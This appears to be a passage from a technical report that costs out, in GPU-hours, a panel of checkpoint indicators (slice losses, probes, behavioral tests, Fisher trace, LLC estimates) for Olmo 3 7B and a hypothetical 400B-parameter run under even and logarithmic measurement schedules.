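The last table prices a panel of indicators for two runs. One is the pretraining of Olmo 3 7B on 5.9 trillion tokens. The other is a hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters, all used for every token, and 40 trillion training tokens. At 400 trillion operations per second per GPU, training takes about 172,000 GPU-hours for the first and 67 million for the second. Each reading consists of:

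- 1 million tokens for slice losses, including repeated random sequences, with activation statistics from the same pass
- 500,000 tokens of labeled text for linear probes
- 1 million tokens of behavioral tests with fixed answers
- 200 generated answers of 500 tokens each, assuming that a generated token takes as much GPU time as 20 scored ones
- 500,000 tokens with gradients for the Fisher trace
- 65.5 million tokens with gradients for a full-model LLC estimate, from four chains of 1,000 steps with 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens per batch

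Even spacing means a reading every 20 billion tokens, often enough to detect reversals like those in Olmo 3. Logarithmic spacing means eight readings each time the token count doubles, starting at 1 billion tokens. Compute is given in GPU-hours.

| | Olmo 3 7B, even | Olmo 3 7B, logarithmic | Larger run, even | Larger run, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of readings | 295 | 101 | 2,000 | 123 |
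| Slice losses and activation statistics | 2.9 | 1.0 | 1,110 | 68 |
| Linear probes | 1.4 | 0.5 | 560 | 34 |
| Fixed-answer tests | 2.9 | 1.0 | 1,110 | 68 |
| Generated answers | 5.7 | 2.0 | 2,220 | 137 |
| Fisher trace | 4.3 | 1.5 | 1,670 | 103 |
| Full-model LLC | 564 | 193 | 218,000 | 13,400 |
| Total | 581 | 199 | 225,000 | 13,800 |
| Share of training cost | 0.34% | 0.12% | 0.34% | 0.02% |
| Disk space if the team keeps every copy | 4 TB | 1.4 TB | 1,600 TB | 98 TB |

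The LLC makes up 97% of the total in every column. It is also the least certain entry, since Ji and colleagues used a full-model budget about 150 times smaller than this one, while a carefully checked estimate might need a larger one. Evenly spaced LLC estimates on the larger run would use more GPU time than all of Olmo 3 7B's pretraining. Everything else in the panel would take about 17 GPU-hours on the Olmo run. At a few dollars per GPU-hour, that probably costs less than an hour of an engineer's time.

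With even spacing, the readings take the same share of training compute in both runs because the longer run has proportionally more of them. If readings are g tokens apart, K = D/g, and the share taken by forward passes is T/(3g) regardless of the run's length. The share falls with scale only if the gaps get wider, as they do with logarithmic spacing.

With even spacing, the first measurement comes at 20 billion tokens, long after the induction circuit has usually formed. Logarithmic spacing covers that early period well, but its last gap is about 500 billion tokens in the Olmo run and 3.3 trillion in the larger one, so it would probably miss a late reversal that lasted less than 40 billion tokens.

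A team can combine the two schedules by starting with logarithmic spacing and switching to even spacing once the gaps reach 20 billion tokens, at about 220 billion tokens. This adds only about 50 readings to the even schedule in either run. The team can measure the indicators that need little compute on the combined schedule and estimate the LLC on the logarithmic one, with extra LLC estimates at checkpoints where another indicator has changed. Each extra estimate would take about 2 GPU-hours on the Olmo run and 110 on the larger one.
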